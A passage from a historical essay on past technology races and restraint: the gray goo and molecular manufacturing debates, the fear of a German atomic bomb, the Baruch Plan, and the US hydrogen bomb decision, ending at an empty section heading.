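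Freitas and Merkle agreed with More that a ban would fail, and added that it would mainly hold back responsible groups working on defences. They cited the law professor Glenn Reynolds's example that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and German missiles later bombarded London. This is weak evidence against a ban, because the law, as Reynolds describes it, applied only to private experiments. The British government could have developed rockets at any time in the following seven decades.

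### A ban on the most dangerous machines

Kurzweil supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute that would commit nanotechnologists not to develop machines that could replicate in a natural environment. Drexler had founded the institute to prepare society for nanotechnology. Another safeguard was Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which replicators have the constructor from von Neumann's design but not the tape, so they have to get their instructions from a secure central computer.

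Freitas studied how runaway replicators might spread, and concluded in 2000 that effective defences should be possible but would take much work to develop and deploy. He proposed an immediate international moratorium on experiments with non-biological machines that could forage and replicate by themselves, but would have allowed simulations, which he considered essential preparation. Joy replied that such a defence looked so "outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

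By then Drexler had decided that tiny self-replicating machines were a needlessly complicated and inefficient way to make things. In 1992 he had published designs for desktop factories that would assemble products from simple chemicals. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that such factories could be highly productive without being able to move about, live off natural resources or evolve. The center pointed out that gray goo would have to move around, protect itself with a shell, carry its own blueprints and computers, digest whatever chemicals it found, and build copies of itself, all in one tiny package. A factory's tiny machines could build things but would be inert if removed from it. Gray goo would therefore not arise by accident, although someone might still make it deliberately.

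With these designs available, a developer would lose little by promising not to make gray goo, because free-living replicators would have almost no commercial or military value. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to prohibit them. However, a ban would do nothing to prevent the arms race that Gubrud feared, because a country could use safe factories to make weapons and more factories. Phoenix and Drexler acknowledged this, and thought that weapons were the greater problem because they would be easier to build than free-living replicators and more likely to attract investment.

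Joy also changed his position. In late 2003 he said that the technologies would not stop developing on their own, and that people should do what they could to give "the good guys a head start". Drexler had recommended much the same thing in 1986.

### Why no race followed

In the early 1990s, Japan was the nearest candidate for a rival in an assembler race. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter from a book that Drexler wrote with two colleagues, describes his 1990 visit there. A university near Tokyo was constructing a building for a nanotechnology centre, and Japan's trade ministry had organised a symposium around his trip. Another chapter, *Policy and Prospects*, contains a scenario in which Japan leads, Europe follows with growing hostility, and the United States joins late but gains speed. Armed forces on all sides then start secret programmes. The symposium and the building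 showed interest in nanotechnology but not a decision to build assemblers, and Japan was an American ally. The Soviet Union, the rival in Drexler's earlier book, broke up five years after that book appeared.

The United States spent heavily on nanotechnology, but not on assemblers. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, writes that scientists who worked on small particles, thin coatings and transistors attracted more interest when they called their work nanotechnology. But the public by then associated the word with miraculous or ravenous "nanobots", which these scientists could not produce and did not want to defend. According to Drexler, the leaders of the field responded by dismissing everything connected with him as nonsense. When the government launched its multi-billion-dollar National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001, he writes, the organisers invited no speakers on molecular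 manufacturing and gave it no money.

Drexler is not neutral on this question, but Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, also found very little support for his ideas in a review from the mid-2010s. The 2015 federal budget included more than $1.5 billion for the initiative, yet nobody was making a focused effort to develop atomically precise manufacturing, the review's term for the kind of production Drexler had in mind. The physicist Richard Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. That is $15 million a year, or about one per cent of the initiative's 2015 budget.

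Scientists also disagreed about whether assemblers could work. Drexler's best-known critic, Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to put atoms in place one by one. The two debated the question in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003. Drexler replied that Smalley had misunderstood him. He said his factories would position reactive molecules very precisely, and that he had discussed only a limited range of materials for them, not a machine that could make any possible object atom by atom. Drexler believed he had made the stronger case, but none of the specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed described the exchange as conclusive.

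Official reviews also left the question open. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such factories would be. It recommended funding experiments to find out. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, reporting that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy notes that the society's criticisms seem to concern Drexler's earlier, free-moving assemblers, and may not apply to the factories.

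### Restraint or difficulty?

The Foresight guideline counts as relinquishment, but it covers machines that hardly anyone wanted. The American funding decision does not count because, if Drexler's account is right, the organisers thought assemblers were a fantasy and wanted to get rid of the fears about them. NASA's managers had likewise let the lunar factory lapse without treating it as a danger.

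Technical difficulty is harder to separate from the lack of a rival. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that progress had stalled because scientists could not agree on whether the factories were feasible or how to develop them. Jones thought the main reason was that the science was hard. In a prisoner's dilemma, having the technology alone is the best outcome, so a government that believed Drexler that assemblers were feasible and militarily powerful would have wanted them even without a rival. As far as outsiders can tell, no government made a serious attempt, which suggests that disbelief in his claims mattered a great deal. But that disbelief may itself have depended on the lack of a rival. As Gubrud predicted, without a threat few people were willing to fund research to find out whether the sceptics were wrong.

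An American crash programme in 1986 would therefore probably have been a mistaken race against a rival that was not making a comparable effort. It might also have started a real race, since Drexler himself expected the Soviet Union to notice the programme and be alarmed. Waiting was less risky than he feared. The specialists Open Philanthropy consulted thought someone watching the field closely would be extremely unlikely to miss dangerous capabilities approaching, unless a government was running a secret Manhattan Project. They disagreed about how plausible such a project was.

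Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that factories that could change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and an agreed approach. The other specialists expected them to take longer. By 2026, about a decade later, there was no public sign that anyone had made that investment, and the 20 years that Joy allowed for the breakthrough had ended in 2020. Scientists have meanwhile learned to fold DNA into three-dimensional shapes and to move single atoms with microscopes, usually for other reasons. If Drexler was right that small, useful steps lead to assemblers, this work could eventually bring them within reach of a five-year effort, the point at which Gubrud expected the race to start.

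## The atomic bomb and the fear of a German one

The United States built the first atomic bombs largely because scientists feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. Germany had started a secret uranium project in 1939, but in June 1942 its leaders decided against a full-scale effort to make a bomb. The American project became enormous only after that decision. In November 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was not going to produce a bomb, yet apparently only one scientist left the American project because of this. In August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which was not close to having its own.

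### From the chain reaction to Einstein's letter

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If splitting one atom released neutrons that split more than one other atom, the process would grow exponentially, as replicators do, and release a vast amount of energy. Szilard had read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which countries fight with atomic weapons, and he was already worried about the Nazis. He did not yet know of any element that would work, but he applied for a patent and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 so that it would stay secret.

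In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. Although the Nazi regime worried him, he published the result almost immediately. Szilard, by then in New York, tried to stop other physicists from publishing the next step. The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. When they discussed this with Edward Teller in March 1939, Teller sided with Szilard, and Fermi agreed to keep quiet.

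Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris did not agree. It published two papers in March and April, and the second showed that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Toby Ord concludes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that nobody could contain the news after that. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a project at once.

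That summer Szilard visited Albert Einstein on Long Island. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it now controlled, and according to Not Even Past, a history website, Szilard thought this could only mean that Germany was developing a bomb. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. In it, they warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely powerful bombs. According to the Library of Congress (2020), neither man was sure that such a bomb would be light enough for an aircraft, and they suggested that a ship might carry it into a port. They asked only for regular contact between the government and the physicists, a secure supply of uranium ore, and help paying for experiments.

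### The slow American start

The letter reached Roosevelt in October. He set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, which began with $6,000 for research and made very slow progress. In August 1940 an army intelligence officer reported that Fermi was "undoubtedly a Fascist" and that Szilard was supposedly very pro-German, and advised against employing either man on secret work. The New York Review of Books notes that Fermi was no fascist and that Szilard was terrified of the Germans.

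American physicists also assumed that a bomb would use slow neutrons, which uranium absorbs more easily, but the heat of such a reaction would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees from the Nazis, considered a bomb that used fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most readily. In February 1940 they calculated that it would need only a pound or two, while a French physicist had published an estimate of 44 tons the year before.

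Frisch and Peierls made the race argument clearly in a secret memorandum to the British government. They wrote that no shelter would protect a large population from an atomic bomb, so the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with one too. They concluded that Britain should start production as soon as possible, even if it never intended to attack with the weapon. Frisch later explained that he had kept pursuing the idea because it was fairly obvious and some German scientists had very probably had it too.

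The memorandum led to a British committee, codenamed MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Briggs received a copy and filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. Both men pressed for action. Roosevelt approved a serious effort in October 1941, and spending rose sharply after General Leslie Groves took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942.

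By Ord's figures, the United States spent $15 million on the bomb in the three years before Groves's appointment and about $1.8 billion in the three years after it. The total was equivalent to only nine days of American war spending. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people and took 0.4 per cent of national income.

The British committee thought that a plant producing ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much. This underestimate made the race argument more persuasive, because almost any large country could have afforded a bomb at the British price. As American spending grew, it should have seemed less likely that Germany was secretly paying for a similar program while losing a war.

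### What Germany was doing

The German project began under the army. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, the historian Mark Walker identifies Kurt Diebner of Army Ordnance as its most important administrator. The chemist Paul Harteck oversaw work on enriching uranium and producing heavy water, which slows neutrons in a reactor. Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and a founder of quantum mechanics, worked on the theory of fission and reactors.

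At first the Germans kept pace with the Americans. By July 1940 they had worked out that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for bombs, now called plutonium. American physicists had reached the same conclusion in May. In April 1942 a German experimental reactor produced more neutrons than the researchers put into it, three months before an American one did.

The German scientists also measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work in a reactor, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard's campaign for secrecy may have kept them from finding the error, because he had persuaded Fermi not to publish accurate measurements. But Soviet scientists published their own measurements in a leading journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice. The German teams also mostly arranged their uranium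 in layers and did not try a more efficient lattice until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. About half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the scientific literature before 1933 had emigrated.

In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists estimated that a bomb would take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the raw materials and workers for other weapons. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, Mark Walker similarly argued that officials and scientists did not think a bomb would be ready in time for a war they expected to win quickly, and that the scientists did not conspire to keep it from Hitler. *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Cameron Reed, 2025), a review of Walker's book, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of Germany's failure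 to build a bomb.

Speer also recalled that Heisenberg could not say for certain that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler did not like the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. *Are you really in a race?* (Haydn Belfield, 2022) lists this among the reasons for the decision. It was probably a minor one, since Speer remembered Hitler joking about it and the practical reasons were enough on their own.

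Neither Ord nor Belfield thinks that Germany came close to a bomb, but they describe its effort differently. Ord rates Germany's political commitment to nuclear work as "moderate" from 1939, while Belfield says that no rival had a serious programme during the war. Much of this disagreement comes from how they use these words. Ord uses "moderate" for a wide range of efforts, including a Japanese programme with about 100 researchers and a Soviet one that had about 20 scientists in 1943. He considers the American commitment much bigger than any other country's, and Belfield seems to call a programme serious only if it was on that scale.

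Ord and Belfield seem to disagree about how close Germany could have come to building a bomb. Ord thinks a German bomb was a serious threat even with hindsight, because the project had early political support and Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. Belfield emphasises the shortage of materials and workers. The V-2 is evidence for both views, because Germany could afford a huge weapons project but had already committed those resources to the rocket. Ord accepts that losing so many exceptional scientists might have made a German bomb impractical anyway.

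### What the Allies knew

American fears peaked in mid-1942, just as Germany was giving up on a full-scale effort. In a June memo, the physicist Arthur Compton, who led the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no access to intelligence about the German project and asked for more to be gathered. His fear appears to have been genuine, but it also suited him because he wanted his own programme to move faster. Others thought Germany might have a two-year lead, according to the Nuclear Museum.

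The Allies did little spying on the German atomic project, which Ord finds puzzling given the trouble they took to sabotage its heavy water. Their ignorance nearly led to another weapon. After Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining reactor in Chicago in December 1942, American scientists began to worry that Germany might have done the same years earlier and might be storing radioactive material to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 some of them were working out which isotopes would make the best poison and how to spread it. They dropped the research when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack.

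The British had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for a scientific publisher in Germany. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. They could follow Heisenberg's movements easily, and they saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would require. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final, since Germany might have enough raw material and its scientists had shown an early interest. He was right that the British were relying mostly on what they had not found. But he wanted every doubt removed before he accepted their conclusion, which was almost impossible until the Allies occupied Germany.

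American officials were already less worried. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a group of congressmen that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of them that it had been in a serious race early on.

Groves had also set up Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies through Italy and France. When it reached Strasbourg in November 1944, the German scientists there refused to talk, but its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found and read their correspondence with Heisenberg, as HistoryNet describes. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945.

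Ord estimates that the United States spent 51 per cent of the bomb's total cost, more than $900 million, in 1944, the year after British intelligence had concluded that there was no real German rival.

### Why the work continued

Joseph Rotblat, the scientist who left, was a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though he does not claim to remember the exact words. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but he felt that this was a betrayal of an ally, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany.

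The slow progress at Los Alamos also changed Rotblat's mind. He reasoned that if a bomb was taking the Americans so long, the Germans were not going to make one first. He stayed some months longer, though, because he could not rule out a German shortcut, he says in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. He asked to leave in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project.

The security service then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He was able to disprove it because some of the dates were wrong. He was still forbidden to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and had to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. He was the only one of them who had acted on the news about Germany, and the others did not hear his reasons from him.

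Rotblat thought most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Those who did have scruples gave him three main reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some feared for their careers. None of these reasons depended on a German bomb, but this account is one man's memory after forty years, and he was not neutral.

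Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, gave his colleagues another reason to continue. The physicist Robert Wilson later recalled organising a meeting there towards the end of the war in Europe to discuss whether to keep working on the bomb. Oppenheimer argued that the world had to learn about the bomb before it set up the United Nations, because if the weapon remained a military secret, countries might fight the next war with it. Teller made a related argument in July 1945, when he suggested that using the bomb in war might show people how terrible it was. Most of the atomic scientists had thought that using the bomb would set a precedent for using it again.

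The target had changed by then. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science, had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. A bomb meant to deter Hitler would have served its purpose if it was never used, but Japan had no bomb to deter, so against Japan it was only a weapon of attack.

Scientists who objected had little say. When Roosevelt gave nuclear policy to a small group of senior officials in 1941, Bush told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. The historian Lisa Jardine recounts in *Counterfactual Bomb* that Einstein wrote to Roosevelt again in March 1945, this time to introduce Szilard and to complain that the scientists had too little contact with the cabinet members who made policy. Roosevelt died in April, before he and Szilard could meet.

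In June a committee at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by the German émigré physicist James Franck, warned the government that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years. The Franck report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make other countries distrust any later American proposal to control the bomb. It recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island.

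An official panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton considered various demonstrations of the bomb, but reluctantly concluded that none was likely to end the war. The panel also told the government that it leaned towards the view that military use would save American lives and improve the prospects for peace. A demonstration could have failed, and the United States had very few bombs. But the panel had mainly considered how to make Japan surrender, while the Franck report was mainly about relations between countries after the war.

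Szilard tried once more with a petition to President Truman, dated 17 July 1945, which 69 colleagues signed. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms, and to consider the danger of an arms race. By then Szilard did not expect to persuade the government. In a passage that Indiana University reproduces, he recalled wanting the scientists "to go on record" against using the bomb on Japanese cities. The petition never reached Truman, and according to Ord, Groves dismissed many of those who had signed it.

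Money was also a consideration. Szilard reported that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason, and it is a terrible justification for bombing a city. There was a better financial argument for *finishing* the bomb. Once the factories existed, completing it cost much less than the whole project, so someone who, with perfect information, would not have started in 1942 might still have wanted to finish in 1945. A race can therefore continue after the fear that began it has gone, even if nobody commits the sunk cost fallacy.

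### The race argument in 1939, 1942 and 1944

In August 1939 nobody knew whether an atomic bomb was possible, but there was reasonable evidence that Germany was interested in one, and it had in fact started a secret project. The response Einstein proposed was small, and his letter led to a few thousand dollars for research. That was worth spending even if a German bomb was unlikely, because the experiments would help show whether there was anything to fear.

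By the summer of 1942 the case for building was much stronger. British calculations had shown that a bomb was probably feasible, and German physicists were as capable as anyone of making the same calculations. A Nazi monopoly would have been so disastrous that even a small probability of one could justify a large programme. No agreement with Hitler was possible in the middle of a war. The scientists' belief that Germany was making a comparable effort turned out to be false, but the decision to build was reasonable on the evidence they had. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article against careless talk of arms races also accepts that the scientists were "surely right" in 1942, but argues that better intelligence could have reduced the need for the project.

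More information could also have sped up the race. Ord thinks that accurate news about Germany before 1942 would probably have accelerated the American programme, and that the Germans would very likely have expanded their own project if they had learned of American progress in 1942. Signs of American work did speed up the German project slightly, so the American programme probably made a German bomb a little more likely, although it also ensured that Hitler would not have the only one.

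Also in the summer of 1942, Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and kill everyone. Compton had just warned that Germany could have atomic bombs within a year, but he later said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance. Further calculations soon convinced the scientists that this could not happen. But secrecy prevented any outside review, and Ord is not fully reassured, because American scientists later underestimated the power of a 1954 hydrogen bomb test by a factor of three.

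In late 1944, anyone who had wanted a bomb only because Hitler might get one had good reason to stop, or at least to slow down and check. Goudsmit's findings were not quite certain, but they agreed with the British assessment, and the Germans were in retreat. Rotblat stopped. Einstein, who had not worked on the project, later said, in the version Time quotes, that he "would never have lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail. Both men had the preferences of a player in a stag hunt, who would rather not build if the rival isn't building.

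The American government wanted to defeat Japan, and some officials wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union, but these were not the reasons many of the scientists had joined the project. The argument for building the bomb before a rival did could have been applied to the Soviet Union instead of Germany, though in that case an agreement was at least worth attempting. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet leadership about the bomb before anyone used it. Ord reports that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt, but Winston Churchill refused to consider the idea. Telling Stalin would have given away less than they thought, because Soviet spies were already reporting on the project.

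### How much sooner did the bomb arrive?

Belfield thinks it plausible that the scientists brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade. He argues that the United States would not have started a crash programme unless many scientists had campaigned for it and volunteered to join, and that the government would have found such spending harder to justify after the war. He speculates that international control, which the Baruch Plan of 1946 failed to achieve, might have had a better chance if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

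The bomb did not depend on Einstein in particular. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that he mattered less than people think, and *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, a chapter on the origins of the bomb, points out that fears of a German programme were widespread. The sequence of events supports them, since Einstein's letter produced a weak committee, and the British report and Oliphant's visit led to a serious effort. But this does not refute Belfield's claim, which is about scientists as a group. Frisch, Peierls, Oliphant and Lawrence were scientists too, and without them American work might have stayed slow for years.

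Belfield disputes the broader argument that some country would have built the bomb soon anyway, saying that countries normally chose not to make a full-scale effort. Germany, Japan, Britain and the Soviet Union all looked into atomic bombs during the war and decided that such an effort would cost too much and probably come too late. This is good evidence that an American bomb in 1945 was not inevitable.

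The wartime experience is weaker evidence about the following decade. The whole American programme cost about 0.75 per cent of one year's national income, so spreading it over ten years would have taken less than a tenth of one per cent a year. A slower programme could also have been cheaper. The wartime project pursued every promising method at once to save time, and its uranium bomb cost about three times as much as its plutonium bomb. After the war, small teams developed centrifuges that enriched uranium about 50 times more efficiently than the wartime methods. Countries would also have built reactors for electricity or submarines, which would have produced plutonium.

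Britain tested a bomb in 1952, even though it was much poorer than the United States. But British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and everyone knew by then that the weapon worked. Without that knowledge, governments would have hesitated for longer. A delay of several years therefore seems more likely than a full decade, although nobody can know.

Even a few months' delay would have mattered, because the war ended only nine days after the first bomb fell. Ord says the Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 people immediately and 140,000 within five months. Defenders of the bombing argue that an invasion of Japan would have killed more, and many estimates made at the time support them. Ord objects that an invasion was necessary only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender. He also thinks it is unclear whether the Soviet declaration of war alone would have made Japan surrender.

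Several readers of Belfield's essay objected that he was judging the scientists with hindsight. One argued that uncertainty about an enemy does not automatically justify scepticism, and that the scientists had to consider what would happen if a murderous regime got the bomb first. Belfield largely agrees about the early years, and had already written that the scientists were arguably right at the time. In his replies he mainly argues that accurate intelligence in 1942 or 1943 would have been valuable, and that the build-up did not stop when such intelligence arrived. The fear of Germany is a much better justification for starting the project than for its pace in 1944.

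Another reader suggested that if the Americans had held back, the Soviet Union might have built the bomb first and used it to conquer an empire. But the Soviet programme owed a great deal to the American one. In 1940 Soviet scientists realised that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of leading American physicists had disappeared from the journals. A British official passed Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs, whom the British had sent to Los Alamos, later supplied detailed designs. Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. After Hiroshima, Stalin knew that the money would not be wasted and immediately expanded his programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

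## The hydrogen bomb and the missile gap

After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed international control of atomic energy but could not agree on terms. Both then developed hydrogen bombs, making them a high priority at about the same time. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In September 1961 American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers.

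### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 a panel of advisers to the US government, with Oppenheimer as its physicist, proposed a way to stop every country from making atomic bombs. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an international authority would own the materials and plants needed to make the bombs. The panel relied more on ownership than on inspectors. It left out any punishment for cheating to avoid suggesting that the United States distrusted the Soviet Union.

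President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to represent the United States in the talks. Baruch kept most of the panel's plan but added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the United Nations Security Council could veto. He presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons first and leave enforcement for later. He also refused to give up the Soviet veto.

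Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The United States was rapidly shrinking its army and relied on the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Soviet Union valued its veto because most members of the United Nations were more closely aligned with the United States. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

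The Baruch Plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States conceded nothing in return at that stage. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the United States could have collected this information and then backed out. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium supplies, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe add that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would probably have seemed to the Soviet leadership like a threat to the country's survival.

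In November 1946 Stalin made one apparent concession, approving a proposal for permanent international inspection in cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. A few weeks earlier, a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any verification. But Stalin continued his crash programme to build the bomb throughout the talks. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

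On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Peter Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The vote had little effect, because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength between the two countries or a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position. American overconfidence was also an obstacle. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, and compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years, so they saw little reason to trade it for an agreement. Underestimating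 a rival can therefore contribute to an arms race too.

### The advice against a hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, led the US government to look for a response. Teller, Lawrence and several other scientists and politicians wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to heat and compress light atoms, mainly deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until they fuse. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power is what an aircraft or ship can carry.

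According to the physicist Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, advocates of the bomb thought the Soviet Union would succeed in building one sooner or later, so an American decision not to build it would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. Teller had held a similar view since at least October 1945, when he wrote to Fermi that if the bomb was possible, they could delay it by some years but not prevent it.

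The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), for their opinion. Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October, with Oppenheimer as chairman. All eight opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb and hoped that countries could somehow avoid developing it.

They supported other work on nuclear weapons. They recommended looking at ways to make more uranium and plutonium for bombs, and putting more effort into atomic weapons for the battlefield. They also supported a planned test of "boosting", which uses a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient. They thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. York emphasises this estimate because critics later accused Oppenheimer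 of exaggerating the technical difficulties to support his moral objections.

The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the bomb. They argued that its only advantage was that it could devastate a vast area at once, so using it would mean deciding to slaughter huge numbers of civilians. They also feared that radioactivity from a few such bombs could affect the whole world.

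The six also answered the argument that the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb first. They thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would have one within ten years. They argued that an American programme would not deter it from trying, and that if it used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with hydrogen bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

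Oppenheimer later had trouble explaining how absolute this position was. At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, the government's lawyer reminded him that he had signed a statement that the bomb "should never be produced". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces the exchange, in which he admitted that the statement opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort. But he said the committee had told the commission that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent.

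Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two members, condemned the bomb even more strongly, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the United States to hold back while inviting other countries to pledge not to develop it. Fermi testified at the same hearing that he had wanted to try "to outlaw the thing before it was born" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, transcript edited by Richard Polenberg, 2002).

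The pledge would have been much easier to verify than the Baruch Plan. According to the committee, nobody could be sure that a design worked without exploding it, and finding a working design might take many tests. Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that the United States could detect preparations advanced enough to lead to a test, even without inspectors on Soviet territory. Neither country would have had to disarm first, because neither had a hydrogen bomb. If the Soviet Union had cheated, it could still have done years of secret design work, but it would not have had a proven weapon and would have faced an American stockpile of atomic bombs.

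Nobody offered the Soviet Union this pledge. Most of the atomic energy commissioners agreed with the committee in opposing the bomb, but President Truman decided in January 1950 to develop it. Advocates of the bomb could claim that no agreement was possible, and Stalin's behaviour in 1946 supported them, but the United States had not tested that claim by seeking an agreement on a weapon that neither side yet had.

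### Who built what, and when

The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb. In June 1948, about a year and a half before Truman's decision, it had set up a group of theorists to design one. The physicist Igor Tamm led the group, which included the young Andrei Sakharov. York dates the high-priority programmes in both countries to late 1949 or early 1950. Truman's decision therefore did not cause the Soviet effort, although American tests may have sped it up later.

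In the United States, Teller and Stanislaw Ulam solved the main problem while preparing for a test in 1951. They found an arrangement in which a small fission explosion could ignite an almost unlimited amount of fusion fuel. The table gives York's figures for the tests that followed. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is the energy of a million tons.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type of device |
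|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First true hydrogen bomb design, but used liquid fuel that was hard to handle |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Very large fission bomb |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4" | A few hundred kilotons | Large fission explosion igniting a small amount of fusion fuel |
| March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, easily adapted for aircraft |
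| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet superbomb | A few megatons | Hydrogen bomb broadly comparable to Bravo |

The Soviet Union tested a bomb comparable to Mike three years after the Americans did. People who call Joe 4 the first Soviet hydrogen bomb put the American lead at only about nine months, which makes Truman's decision look as if it came just in time. But Joe 4 was a different kind of device, which needed a lot of fission to burn a little fusion fuel and so could not produce an arbitrarily large explosion. No one in January 1950 could have known how long the Soviet Union would take, and even the optimists on the advisory committee had said only that Soviet success within ten years was uncertain.

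### Could the United States have waited?

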